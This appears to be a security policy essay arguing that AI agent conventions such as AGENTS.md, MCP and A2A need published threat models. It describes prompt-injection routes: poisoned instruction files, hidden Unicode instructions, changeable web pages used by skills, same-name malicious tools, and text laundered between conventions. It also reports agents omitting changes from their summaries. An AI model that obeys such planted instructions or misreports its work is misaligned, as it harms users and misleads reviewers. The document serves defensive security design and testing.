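Suppose a free mapping library has three maintainers. Anyone may propose a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The project's AGENTS.md explains how to build and test the code. Priya, who doesn't know the maintainers, downloads the project and asks her coding agent to fix a bug. A threat model for this use of AGENTS.md could begin like this.

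| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assets | The project's code; the passwords, keys and other files on Priya's computer; an accurate account of what the agent changed |
| Who can write the file | The maintainers; anyone whose change they accept; anyone who takes over a maintainer's account; any program on Priya's computer that can write to the folder |
| What the agent may do | Read and edit the project, run its tests, and use the internet if Priya allows it |
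| Trust boundaries | Where the project arrives on Priya's computer; where a file becomes instructions; where the agent runs a command; where a reviewer relies on the agent's summary |
| Assumptions | The operating system and the agent's own software are sound; Priya's settings determine what the agent may do |
| Out of scope | An attacker who already controls the computer, because he could change the agent itself; faults in the model's training, because the format can't affect them |

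The assets include an accurate account of the agent's changes, because in NVIDIA's test a poisoned AGENTS.md led the agent to leave a change it had made out of the summary.

The list of writers is perhaps the most useful part, because many developers would think of the maintainers and forget the programs on their own computer. Li and colleagues point out that any skill able to write to the disk can add instructions to AGENTS.md. The agent will then follow those instructions in later sessions that don't use the skill, and deleting the skill won't remove them.

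The next part of the document covers the defences that the convention could require or recommend, listing which attacks they counter and which remain possible. AGENTS.md currently requires none of these defences.

| Attack | Defence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger proposes a harmful change to the file | A maintainer reviews every change to it | The reviewer misses an instruction that looks harmless |
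| Somebody hides instructions in invisible characters | The agent displays such characters or rejects the file | Harmful instructions in plain sight |
| A library or skill rewrites the file after Priya has approved it | The agent asks for approval again | Priya approves without reading |
| The file orders the agent to do something Priya hasn't allowed | Software outside the model enforces her settings | Any harm within those settings |
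| The file refers to a web page that later changes | The agent treats the page as untrusted text | The model follows the page anyway |
| The maintainers wrote a harmful file from the start | Priya decides whether to trust the project | Most of the attack |

Invisible characters are a documented danger. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the company Pillar Security used them to hide instructions in the rule files of coding assistants. The model could read the instructions, but they were invisible to a person looking at the file. GitHub Copilot and Cursor then wrote code with a hidden weakness and didn't mention it in their replies.

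The agent can detect that a program has rewritten the file by storing a hash of the version Priya approved. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Li and colleagues propose this for skills, but warn that people will tire of approving every update, so they suggest asking again only when the change is large enough. That would be risky for instruction files, because in experiments the paper cites, three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent. It would probably be better to ask about every change but show only the lines that differ.

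A hash also can't protect Priya from a web page that the file mentions, because the page can change while the file stays the same. The security company Air Security exploited this with a skill that had harmless files but consulted an outside page. The company changed the page after the skill passed review and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. According to Li and colleagues, the company also found that about one in eight of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside instructions. The threat model has to list this attack as still open, so that careful users know to keep their agents offline when working on unfamiliar projects.

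### Two rules that a tester can check

Two lines of this threat model, the one on rewritten files and the one on Priya's settings, can become binding requirements:

- An agent MUST NOT load an AGENTS.md file as instructions unless the user has approved a file with exactly those contents for that folder.
- An agent MUST NOT accept anything in an AGENTS.md file as the user's permission for an action.

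To test the rule on loading, a tester approves a file, changes one letter, gives the agent a simple task and records what the software sends to the model. The agent fails if the altered text appears among its instructions before the tester approves it. The tester should then repeat this with a file that changes halfway through a task, as in NVIDIA's test.

The rule has to specify that approval comes before loading. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious project's settings run commands before the user was asked whether to trust the project.

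To test the rule on permission, the tester replaces the model with a small program that always requests the same forbidden command. The AGENTS.md file contains a claim that the user has approved all commands, and the program repeats it. The agent passes if its software still refuses the command or asks the user. Because a fixed program replaces the model, the result should be the same every time and doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion.

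By contrast, nobody could test a rule that agents "MUST ignore malicious instructions" without defining "malicious". An instruction to upload the test results might be malicious in one project and routine in another. A2A's requirement to sanitise content against injection attacks has the same weakness.

The two rules would still leave Priya at risk. If she approves a harmful file, the agent may damage anything her settings allow it to change. The rule on loading also doesn't prevent the model from opening an unapproved AGENTS.md as an ordinary document and following it. The threat model should include this limitation next to the rule.

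### Who has to do what

The project's maintainers write the file, so they should review changes to it as carefully as changes to the code. They should also keep passwords out of it and avoid sending agents to outside pages for instructions. The format can recommend these practices, but an attacker who writes his own file will ignore them, so the other duties can't depend on their being followed.

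Agent makers have the most to do, because they control the software between the file and Priya's computer. They have to follow the two binding rules, make hidden characters visible and record which version of the file was in use. They also have to make approval practical. A large project can have dozens of these files, and a user who had to approve them one at a time would soon stop reading them. An agent could instead show all the files together and ask again only when one changes.

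Users have to decide whether to trust the project, limit what the agent may do, and look at the changes themselves instead of relying on the summary. These are the weakest defences in the document. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows in two MCP clients, Claude Desktop and Cline, displayed every detail of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to see the full values. An attacker could put stolen data out of sight. A threat model that relies on the user to check something should therefore require the agent maker to show it clearly.

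### What changes for a tool-use protocol

A developer can read an AGENTS.md file before her agent does, but she can't approve the results of a tool call in advance. An MCP host could store a hash of each tool's description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the description changes. This wouldn't work for results, because many tools, such as a weather lookup, are supposed to return different results over time. The threat model for a tool-use protocol would have to treat every result as text possibly written by an attacker, and focus on what the agent may do after reading it.

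It would also have to establish which server a tool belongs to. Anbiaee and colleagues set up two servers, one controlled by an attacker, that offered a payment tool with the same name. They then built a client that chose between the two tools in several ways. When the client took the first match and the attacker's server was listed first, all 100 calls went to the attacker. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, 52 of 100 calls went to the attacker.

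These numbers are almost inevitable, because a client that takes the first match will choose whichever server comes first. The experiment doesn't show how often real products make this mistake. But Anbiaee and colleagues also stated the rule the client broke: a call meant for one provider must never run on another. A protocol's threat model could include that rule as a MUST, and any host maker could test it with two servers that share a tool name.

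### When agents combine conventions

Text can gain authority as it passes from one convention to another. Suppose an agent calls an MCP tool that returns a web page, and the page advises developers to skip a security check. In MCP, the page is data from an untrusted source. If the agent saves the advice in AGENTS.md as a note for later, the next agent to open the project will read it as an instruction. Neither convention has a rule that prevents this.

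The hash would help here if the agent also asked for approval of its own changes. A threat model for AGENTS.md that covered only outside attackers might exempt those changes, so the list of writers covers any program on Priya's computer, including the agent.

Anbiaee and colleagues warn of confusion, downgrade and relay attacks when people combine protocols that define identity and trust differently. In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets both sides to use the weaker protocol's rules. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards a genuine message to a setting where it means something else. They recommend that any bridge between protocols preserve information about who sent a message, what the sender can do, and where the content came from. The bridge should also tie the message to the protocol it was meant for.

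Messages between agents need a similar limit. A malicious skill could take over one agent, which could then send harmful instructions to agents that never installed the skill. Li and colleagues found no documented case of this with skills, so they infer the risk from the design and from research on other systems. They propose that the receiving agent give messages from other agents no more authority than a user's request. A2A's threat model could include this rule, but it would work only if each agent still tracked where its text came from after saving it to a file.

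Each of the four separate threat models would therefore need a short section on what its convention receives from other conventions and what it sends to them. Because AAIF hosts all four conventions, one group could check that these sections agree.

### If prompt injection has no complete fix

A sceptic could say that this effort would only produce an admission of defeat. If the model may follow any text it reads, an honest threat model for any agent convention would be a single sentence saying so, which everyone in the field already knows.

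The sceptic is right about the most direct attack. Li and colleagues explain that to recognise a harmful instruction in a skill, the agent would need to know precisely what the skill is supposed to do, which it can't learn from a short description. Training a model to prioritise trusted text doesn't help, because the attacker's instructions are already in the trusted part. The same is true of AGENTS.md.

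But most of the other attacks have remedies. Of the 19 that Li and colleagues list, they judge that nine can be countered without changing the specification and eight by changing it. The two that remain open are the direct attack and the survival of copies after a marketplace has removed a malicious skill. The count understates the problem, since they also consider the threats built into the format's structure the most severe. Even so, designers who dismissed the subject as unsolvable would neglect 17 attacks that they or the agent makers could do something about.

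The danger also depends on the software around the model, not just the model itself. Huang and colleagues tried four tool poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients, six of which used the same model. All four succeeded in Cursor, while Claude Desktop blocked three and partly blocked the other. The test was small, and much of the protection came from the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show which client features work best.

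A threat model can also admit a risk in enough detail for readers to act on it. For example, Priya could learn that whoever writes AGENTS.md may be able to control the agent, and could then read any file the agent can read and send it anywhere the agent can connect. She could respond by moving her keys to another account or disconnecting the agent from the internet. A bank might decide not to use the format for outside projects at all. The sceptic's criticism would be fair if the threat model contained only the sentence "Prompt injection remains possible", because Priya would learn almost nothing from it.

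### Whether publishing threats helps attackers

Attackers can learn from a public threat model which defences are missing. The one for AGENTS.md would state that agents may follow instructions on a web page that changes after approval, and someone who had never thought of this might try to exploit it. Writing harmful instructions takes no special skill, so even a general description could be enough to get an attacker started.

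None of the five analyses measures whether publication led to more attacks, but they show how much is already public, including worked examples of tool poisoning, lists of weaknesses and accounts of real campaigns. The conventions are public too, and attackers can study them for as long as they like. The developers of a small agent have much less time, and they need to know about every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Publishing a threat model therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers, although this is a judgement.

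The balance is different for a newly discovered flaw in a particular product. If researchers publish a working attack before the maker has a fix, users can do little to protect themselves. Huang and colleagues say they informed the companies whose clients they tested. A threat model can be published after the fix, or it can describe the weakness without the steps needed to exploit it. This is harder when the weakness is in the convention itself, because a plain description of the design may be most of what an attacker needs, and the fix may take months.

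Details of a particular installation can stay private. Shen and colleagues' list of 38 threats includes the information that MCP servers give to anyone who connects, such as tool names that reveal powerful functions and descriptions that mention internal computers. A bank's threat model would contain much more of this, including which servers the bank runs and which it has not yet secured, so the bank has good reason to keep it private. The convention's threat model has to reach everyone who builds on the convention, and maintainers can't keep it secret if they send it to thousands of unknown developers.

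## What would the work cost, and could it keep up with the pace of change?

A first threat model for an agent convention would probably take a small team several days, and most updates should take much less. MCP's maintainers already do some of this work at their current speed. Their proposals for the July 2026 release covered most of the new risks that two security companies warned about before the release took effect. But one important rule about access to other people's tasks appeared in a proposal and not in the published text.

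### Hours spent and threats found

In a 2018 field study, *The Battle for New York*, Stevens and colleagues introduced threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. A month later, 20 of the 25 were using it in their daily work without further prompting. The organisation then adopted some of the defences the staff had designed. After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues credited these defences with blocking 541 intrusion attempts, preventing the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealing with vulnerabilities in three public-facing servers.

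The study had no comparison group, so the staff might have thought of some of these defences anyway. They were also unusually well placed to benefit, because they could change the systems they had analysed. People who write a convention can change only the specification, and must rely on thousands of developers to read it.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured the effort more directly in *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*. They asked 57 master's students in computer science to apply STRIDE to a software design. The students found a little under two valid threats an hour. About four in five of the threats they listed were correct, but they missed roughly two-thirds of the threats they should have found.

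At that rate, listing 38 threats, the number in Shen and colleagues' analysis of MCP, would take a little over twenty hours. Maintainers know their own protocol and should be faster than students, but they would also have to agree on which threats are out of scope, which could easily take longer than listing them. Overlooked threats are a bigger concern than the time. If experienced engineers miss even half as many as the students did, a single pass by one team will leave serious gaps, and the document will need outside readers.

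### What language models can take over

Lotfi and colleagues' analysis of A2A gives some idea of how far language models can reduce the cost. A full run cost $41, probably less than an hour of a security engineer's time. But the model was useful only when given a formal map of the protocol to search. Building that map took expertise, and people still had to review the model's findings. Newer models may reduce this work, but somebody will still have to decide which attacks the convention should guarantee protection against.

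Models are also good at gathering evidence. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed removing sessions from MCP. To estimate how many servers this would break, a model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers. In 90.0% of them, the application did not use the session identifier. Another 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. Reading 1,000 projects by hand would have taken weeks. But the proposal gives no error rate for the classifications, and the 2.5% and 0.5% figures represent only about 25 and 5 projects, so a few mistakes would change them considerably.

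A third use is clerical. MCP's conformance repository, which holds the tests for whether software follows the specification, includes a skill for coding agents that drafts part of the paperwork. According to SkillsMP's *new-sep*, the skill reads the changes a proposal makes to the specification, extracts each formal requirement and suggests a test for it. Such a tool can save a lot of copying, but it can't find a requirement that is missing from the specification.

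### Five releases in 630 days

MCP has had five dated releases, and the last four all changed its authorization rules. The changes in this table come from *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

| Release | Days since the previous one | Authorization rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | None; developers made their own arrangements |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
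| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Access tokens must be tied to a particular server |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | A new recommended way for clients to register with login providers |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | The older way of registering deprecated; clients must check the provider's identifier when a response includes it |

The whole series of releases fits into 630 days. McQuistin and colleagues found that the average RFC published in 2020 had taken 1,170 days from first draft to publication. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers a run of releases and the second covers a single document. Individual MCP proposals vary widely in how long they take to reach a release. The proposal to remove the opening handshake, which dates from June 2025, took 405 days, while Alexander's took 139.

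A threat model that took three years to approve would clearly be useless for MCP, but the parts of the protocol change at very different speeds. Models have read tool descriptions written by strangers since the first release, so a good account of tool poisoning from 2024 would have needed few changes to its description of the design. The authorization section would have needed revising four times, but OAuth's own documents already contained much of the analysis for it.

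The intervals between releases have also grown since June 2025. Some of the fastest work now happens in extensions, which are optional additions to the core protocol. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists an Events extension dated 5 October 2026 that is already final. A threat model updated only with the core releases would not cover it.

### The July 2026 release as a test

The July release removed MCP's sessions, so each request has to contain whatever the server needs to process it. As a result, the client holds more of the server's information.

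The project froze the release candidate on 21 May. A week later, Pik (2026), writing for the company Backslash Security, published a list of risks in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, writing for Akamai, published another list in *The New MCP Specification* before the final version appeared in July. The table compares their main warnings about the new design with the text of the four proposals that introduced it.

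| Risk | Proposal | Did the proposal cover it? | Force of its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody guesses or steals the identifier of another user's data | SEP-2567 | Yes | Advice only |
| A client alters saved state, or sends state that belongs to someone else | SEP-2322 | Yes | MUST |
| The header of a request contradicts its contents | SEP-2243 | Yes | MUST |
| A developer exposes passwords or keys in headers | SEP-2243 | Yes | SHOULD NOT |
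| A server believes what a client writes about itself | SEP-2575 | No | None |
| A malicious tool gives the agent an attacker's identifier | SEP-2567 | Only indirectly | Advice only |

Alexander's proposal, SEP-2567, calls the identifiers that replaced sessions "handles". Alexander expected handles to end up in chat logs and in other agents' prompts, so the proposal advises servers to check on every call that the logged-in user is allowed to use the handle. It advises servers without logins to make handles very hard to guess, with at least 128 bits of randomness, and to let them expire.

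Pik presents stolen handles as a new danger, because models never saw the old session identifiers. Alexander is more careful, acknowledging that handles are more exposed but pointing out that the old identifiers were not safe either. MCP's official Python SDK accepted a session identifier without checking that the logged-in user had created the session.

Alexander explicitly makes none of this advice binding, because the protocol treats a handle as ordinary text and cannot recognise one. The warning reached developers as a firmer rule on MCP's best-practices page.

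SEP-2322, *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), covers tools that need to ask the user a question partway through a call. The server sends the client the question and a record of the work so far, and the client returns the record with the answer. A dishonest client could change a payment amount in the record, or return a record that the server had created for another user. The proposal therefore requires servers to validate the record. If the record contains user-specific data, servers MUST also bind that data to the user cryptographically and check it when it comes back.

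Zavodchik and colleagues acknowledge that the specification contains this warning but object that it leaves each developer to build the defence. The project has done much of that work for users of the official Python SDK. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the SDK can seal each record before it leaves the server and verify it on return. This is probably the best result that documenting a threat can have, because developers get the protection without needing to understand the attack.

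SEP-2243, a Model Context Protocol proposal, copies some details of each request, such as the tool's name, into headers that network equipment can read quickly. An attacker might name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the request itself, so that a firewall approves the request and the server runs the dangerous tool. The proposal requires servers that read the request to reject any mismatch. It also warns developers not to copy passwords, keys or personal information into headers.

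The clearest omission is in SEP-2575, *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), which removed the opening handshake. Its security section is three sentences long. Hefner and Roth require servers to authenticate every request separately, then state that the proposal "does not introduce additional security concerns". They could have included a threat that Zavodchik and colleagues describe, in which a client claims in a request's metadata to be an authenticated administrator and the server accepts the claim without checking it.

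This example is weaker than it looks. Akamai's researchers describe the metadata field as new, but Hefner and Roth were adding entries to an existing field. A server would also have to be very carelessly written to accept a client's unverified claim that it had logged in. Even so, the proposal moved more information into that field and made part of it compulsory, so a one-line warning would have been worth including.

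Pik's example of a malicious tool is more specific to agents. The tool's output might tell the model to use a handle that the attacker controls, so the user's agent saves its work where the attacker can read it. The ownership check Alexander recommends would normally stop this, because the handle would belong to a different user, but servers without logins can't make that check. SEP-2243 warns that a model may influence the values in headers, but the security sections of the other three proposals don't cover attacks made through the model.

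The outside lists also contain mistakes. Model Context Protocol deprecated Roots, a feature for telling a server which folders an agent is working in, but the feature still works for now. Pik writes that the release abolishes Roots and so removes the barrier around a user's files. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes Roots as a way for the client to "advertise" folders, and an advertised limit protects nothing if the server ignores it. An official threat model could have stated what Roots did and did not protect before anyone relied on it.

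Four of the six risks in the table were therefore in the proposals, and a fifth was partly covered. The two sets of lists aren't independent, though, because Akamai's researchers had read the specification, including its warnings, and may have taken some of their risks from it. Reviewers may also have asked for some of the warnings late in the process, since the proposals don't show when each sentence was written. The result is good evidence that MCP's designers can describe attackers when they try, but weaker evidence about how many attacks everyone missed.

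### A requirement that disappeared

Neither list included the most serious documented gap. The July release moved Tasks, the Model Context Protocol's system for long-running jobs, into an extension. The server starts a job and gives the client a task identifier, which the client uses to ask for the result. SEP-2663, the proposal for the extension, requires the server to return a finished task's result to a client that asks for it.

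The proposal also required servers to check on every request that the client had permission to access the task. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) reports that this requirement is missing from the published extension, which contains the other three points of the proposal's security section word for word. A server could therefore follow the extension's rules and still let an outsider who found a task identifier in a log read the result, answer questions meant for the user or cancel the job.

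MCP's core rules on access tokens establish that the caller may use the service, but not that the caller owns a particular task. A2A includes a check for task ownership.

Mindgard, the security company that discovered the omission, thinks it was an accident. The company found it the day before the release, partly by searching the extension for words such as "auth", "owner" and "identity" and finding none. It reported the omission to MCP's maintainers on 30 July and disclosed it publicly on 20 August (*The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, 2026). The proposal's author had already identified the threat and written a suitable rule, so preventing the omission required comparing two short lists rather than doing more analysis.

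Developers can make this mistake even when the rule exists. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* reports that the official Python SDK's experimental version of tasks also failed to check who owned them. The flaw affected only servers that had switched the feature on, and a later version of the SDK fixed it. The SDK apparently followed the earlier design for tasks, whose proposal had a full section on authorization, according to Mindgard.

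In the earlier proposal, servers were also asked to limit the rate of task requests, and this too was dropped from the new text. Zavodchik and colleagues separately warn that an attacker could start a job that needs a lot of computation with a single request that takes little effort to send, then disconnect. A threat model carried forward from one version to the next would have given the people revising the text a list to check before they deleted anything.

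### Revising only what changes

Maintainers can ask each proposal's author to identify the lines of the threat model it affects, rather than rewrite the whole model for every release. The changes for the removal of sessions might have looked like this.

| Part of the threat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies a user's basket | A session identifier in a header | A handle in the conversation |
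| Who can see it | The client, the server and equipment between them | The same parties, plus the model and anyone who reads the conversation |
| Defence | The server checks who owns the session | The server checks who owns the handle |
| What remains possible | Theft, if the server skips the check | Theft, if the server skips the check or has no logins |

This would take an author perhaps an hour, and most of the material is already in Alexander's proposal. The second line is the important one because it would prompt a reviewer to ask what happens if the model reads something containing malicious instructions, which Alexander's security section does not discuss.

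Many proposals would need only one sentence about the threat model. For example, the July release also changed the error code for a missing resource, and whoever proposed that change could reasonably write that it affected no line of the threat model. A reviewer can check that statement against a list, which isn't possible with a general claim that a change has no security impact.

Each version of the threat model should carry the same date as the release it describes. Old threat models would remain useful because many servers will keep running old releases. MCP's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. Sessions had no such period, but Alexander expected servers that depend on them to stay on the previous version until they could migrate. An operator running both old and new servers needs to know that a stolen session identifier is a danger on the old ones and a stolen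 handle is a danger on the new ones. Extensions would need their own dated threat models, since they can change between core releases.

Line-by-line updates will miss dangers that arise from several proposals together, so somebody also has to read the whole release. MCP could do this between the release candidate and the final version, a period that lasted 68 days in 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the project intended this period for developers to test the changes against real workloads. Pik's list appeared seven days into it. Reviewers could examine the whole threat model during the testing without delaying the release, unless they found a problem serious enough to justify a delay.

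### Matching every rule to a test

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted a rule in 2026 that could help keep a threat model accurate. Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes the protocol's visible behaviour can't become final until its tests are ready. MCP also requires a traceability file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal's specification section, along with a test for each one or a reason for excluding it.

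The rule about headers suits this system well because a tester can send a request whose header names one tool and whose body names another, then check that the server rejects it. If a later change breaks that defence, the test will fail.

The rule can still miss security requirements in two ways. First, it covers only a proposal's specification section, and authors often put security requirements in the security section. Hefner and Roth's requirement that servers not let anyone bypass authentication is there, as is SEP-2243's ban on trusting header values for security decisions, so neither strictly needs a line in the file. Second, SEP-2484 exempts proposals that only recommend ways to harden an implementation. It also requires no extra tests for security.

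Second, whoever writes the file can exclude a requirement they consider impossible to observe. This happened to the missing rule on tasks, which Mindgard found in the traceability file, marked as internal server policy that could not be tested without depending on a particular login system. So somebody had read the requirement and considered how to test it, but it was still absent from the published extension.

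The exclusion is debatable. A tester with two accounts could create a task with the first and request its result with the second. If the server returned the result, it would fail the test. Each server has its own way of logging in, so its operator would have to supply the accounts, which is inconvenient for an automatic test suite but possible. SEP-2484 distinguishes requirements that nobody can observe from those that current tools can't yet test, and it calls for a tracking issue for the second kind, where the rule on tasks arguably belonged.

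Each exclusion identifies something that developers have to do and that no test will check, which is what the assumptions section of a threat model is for. Maintainers could copy the security-related exclusions into that section at every release. They could also use the file to confirm that each requirement in a proposal appears in the published text. A simple program could do most of that comparison, and it would probably have caught the missing rule on tasks before release.

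### Would it slow useful work or drive it elsewhere?

Under the Model Context Protocol's guidelines, a proposal needs a sponsor and a prototype before the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, will accept it. The author must then update the message formats, complete a reference implementation and see that the tests are finished. Requiring a threat model as well could discourage volunteers, especially those with no background in security.

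The July proposals suggest that lack of time isn't the main reason for thin security analysis, though two proposals can't establish a pattern. Hefner and Roth's proposal existed for more than a year before the release, which was enough time to write more than its three-sentence security section. Alexander's took about a third of that time and discussed exposure, theft, servers without logins and a weakness in the existing SDK.

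The amount of work would depend on when the threat model is due. In MCP, tests are due after a proposal is accepted, so that authors don't waste effort on proposals the maintainers reject. A threat model can't wait entirely until then, because the design is easiest to change before acceptance. An author could supply the affected lines with the proposal and complete the wording once the specification text is ready.

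A demanding rule could also push work outside the process. AGENTS.md spread without a committee vote, and a company can always add a private feature to its own products. Within MCP, the guidelines encourage authors to try an idea as an extension first where they can. Requiring threat models only for the core protocol would give authors another reason to choose an extension, and the example of Tasks suggests that extensions should not get less scrutiny.

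One answer is to exempt experiments, provided they carry a notice that nobody has analysed their security. The notice would have to be consistent across a project's documents. Mindgard found that the Tasks repository called the extension experimental and unofficial while the release notes called it official. A developer who read only the release notes would have had no reason for extra caution. The exemption should end once a project starts to recommend an extension for general use.

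People who leave the process to build a private feature also give up support in the official SDKs and compatibility with other companies' agents, which are the reasons for joining a shared convention. Avoiding a few hours of analysis is unlikely to justify that loss for a protocol feature. It might for a simple file format that needs no SDK, although a threat model for such a format can also be very short.

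The objection would be much stronger against a requirement for formal proofs or for the years of scrutiny that TLS 1.3 received. Few agent conventions could attract that much expert attention, and MCP would have gone through several releases in the meantime. Skipping the analysis also causes delays, but they come later and affect more people. Mindgard estimated that restoring the rule on tasks would take one paragraph if the maintainers acted quickly, but that waiting eighteen months would mean coordinating corrections across four SDKs and every company selling MCP gateways.

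## Who could require threat models, and how would a requirement be enforced?

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is in the best position to require threat models for agent conventions. It hosts all four of the main ones and decides which new projects to accept, and related foundations already have rules it could copy. Registries could ask for a shorter analysis of a file format. Governments can compel the companies that sell agents but have little power over the conventions themselves. Large customers and agent makers can refuse a convention for any reason. The IETF can block a document, but that doesn't help here because the four projects publish their own specifications.

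### What the Agentic AI Foundation asks of projects

AAIF places each project at one of three stages and judges it on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) sets out the conditions, which changed when the foundation added Sandbox as its lowest stage.

| Stage | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case for the project |
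| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a sponsor on the Technical Committee accepts |
| Impact | Use on a wide scale |

None of these conditions concerns security. AAIF does advise applicants that it looks for projects ready to operate with "clear governance and security practices", but a project could probably satisfy that by providing an email address for reporting flaws.

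The foundation could enforce something stricter. The procedure in AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Project Proposals*, which predates Sandbox, requires a project to get votes from more than half of all Technical Committee members and then the Governing Board's approval. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made tangible progress. Sandbox projects have a checkpoint at six months and must apply for Growth within twelve, or the committee starts discussing whether to archive them.

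The simplest change would be to require a threat model in the growth plan. Projects would have up to a year to write it, and a committee member already has to read the plan. Surtani defends Sandbox by arguing that governance is "cheap to install and expensive to retrofit" while a project is young. He is writing about who controls a project, but DNSSEC's late threat analysis suggests that security is also easier to build in early than to add later.

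A requirement that applied only to new projects would not cover the four conventions that most people use. AAIF could ask A2A for a threat model when it applies to move from Growth to Impact, but a project that stayed at Growth would never have to write one. The foundation could instead set a deadline for every project it hosts, but it would need a credible penalty. Threatening to archive MCP would not be credible, because developers would keep downloading it and the foundation would lose its best-known project. Refusing promotion, or publishing a list of projects without a threat model, would be milder and more credible.

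### Rules that related foundations already have

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also belongs to the Linux Foundation, awards badges to projects that follow good practice. To earn silver, the second of its three badges, a project must publish an assurance case, a written argument that it meets its security requirements. OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)* requires the assurance case to describe the threat model and identify the trust boundaries. Projects can mark many of the other criteria "not applicable", for instance if they produce no software, but not the assurance case. So even a file format like AGENTS.md could not earn the silver badge without a threat model.

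But OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* describes the badge as free and voluntary, with projects certifying themselves. LF Energy's *OpenSSF Best Practices* records that CoMPAS, an open-source project for the electricity industry, compared itself with the silver criteria and found that, as far as the team knew, nobody had written the assurance case. The team listed writing one as a "possible action", but the criteria didn't oblige it to do so.

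A foundation can require such a badge. In a 2020 draft of its rules, LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation body, required projects to hold the silver badge before reaching its incubation stage. AAIF could add the same requirement in one line, but it would also be adopting the rest of the silver criteria, including those on coding style and test coverage.

OpenSSF's newer checklist, the Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline, has three levels. In the August 2026 version (OpenSSF, *OSPS Baseline checklist*, 2026), Level 2 requires a security assessment of the most likely and damaging problems. At Level 3, a project MUST "perform" threat modelling and an analysis of the places where an attacker could get in. Unlike other items on the checklist, this one doesn't explicitly require documentation, so a project could apparently meet it without sharing the results.

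The Baseline also fits instruction files badly. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) applies Level 1 to any project but Levels 2 and 3 only to "code" projects, and defines code as deterministic instructions that a computer can execute. A language model may follow the same AGENTS.md differently on different days, so however many people used the format, it would fall under only Level 1, which doesn't mention threat modelling. MCP's software development kits are code and would qualify for Level 3, but a team could analyse the kits thoroughly without examining the protocol's own rules.

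The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is the closest precedent for what AAIF might do, and Surtani acknowledges that AAIF took it as a model. CNCF hosts Kubernetes and other software for running services in data centres. Its *$PROJECT Incubation Due Diligence*, a form for reviewers, lists a security self-assessment and OpenSSF's lowest badge as requirements for the middle stage. For the top stage, *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence* adds a third-party security review but only suggests the silver badge.

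CNCF TAG Security's *Self-assessment*, the outline that projects follow, covers most of a threat model under other names. Projects describe the system's parts, what isolates them from one another, the steps each part performs and the security checks along the way. They also state what the project guarantees and list its "non-goals", things that a reasonable reader might wrongly expect it to prevent. In the outline's example, an imaginary program lets only people with a key change its data, and stopping a keyholder from filling the disk is a non-goal. None of the four agent conventions has such a list. The outline recommends threat modelling the critical parts but has no heading for attackers, which would be a serious omission for MCP or A2A.

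CNCF enforces the rule. Its Technical Oversight Committee closes incomplete applications, and a project has to fill the gaps before it can reapply. Moving up a stage then takes a two-thirds vote of the committee. In August 2026, angellk submitted a self-assessment for the Meshery project because incubation required it (*docs(meshery): add security self-assessment for incubation*, 2026). The document lists five past vulnerabilities, all SQL injection and all fixed. That pattern is useful to anyone considering Meshery, and the maintainers might not have written it down if they hadn't been applying.

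### Registering a file format

A small file format can be subject to a security rule without going through a full standards process. Software that sends a file over the internet usually labels the kind of data with a media type, such as text/html or image/png. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the list of these types. Anyone who wants to add one fills in a form with a field for security considerations, and A2A's specification already contains such a form.

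*Media Type Registration* (RFC 6838, Freed and colleagues, 2013) requires a security analysis for types in the standards tree, which is mainly for formats from recognised standards bodies. It only encourages the analysis for a company's or individual's own type. All applicants must still disclose the risks they know about, and must not confuse "no security issues" with "not assessed". That last rule would have been useful for RFC 8342, which states that it has no security impact.

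The rules don't require a format to be safe. *MIME Registration* (Freed and Klensin, 2005), a related procedure, states the principle for another kind of entry: the type need not be free from risks, "but it is required that the known risks be identified". Maintainers who can't prevent prompt injection could comply with such a rule immediately.

RFC 6838 also asks authors to consider whether a format can contain directives that act on the recipient's files. Its example is PostScript, a language for describing printed pages that is also a programming language. The same question applies to AGENTS.md and SKILL.md, which are written in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists in plain text. *The text/markdown Media Type* (Leonard, 2016), which registered Markdown as a media type, calls it "relatively harmless" when software treats it as plain text, but warns that the danger grows when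 software converts it into web pages, which can run scripts.

That analysis was sensible for a format that people read, but it doesn't describe a coding agent, for which the plain text is the dangerous part. If AAIF registered a separate media type for instruction files, it would have to disclose that risk. *Media Type Registration*, a draft by Nottingham and Resnick (2026), would revise the registration rules, so somebody could propose adding a question about whether software is likely to follow a file's text as instructions.

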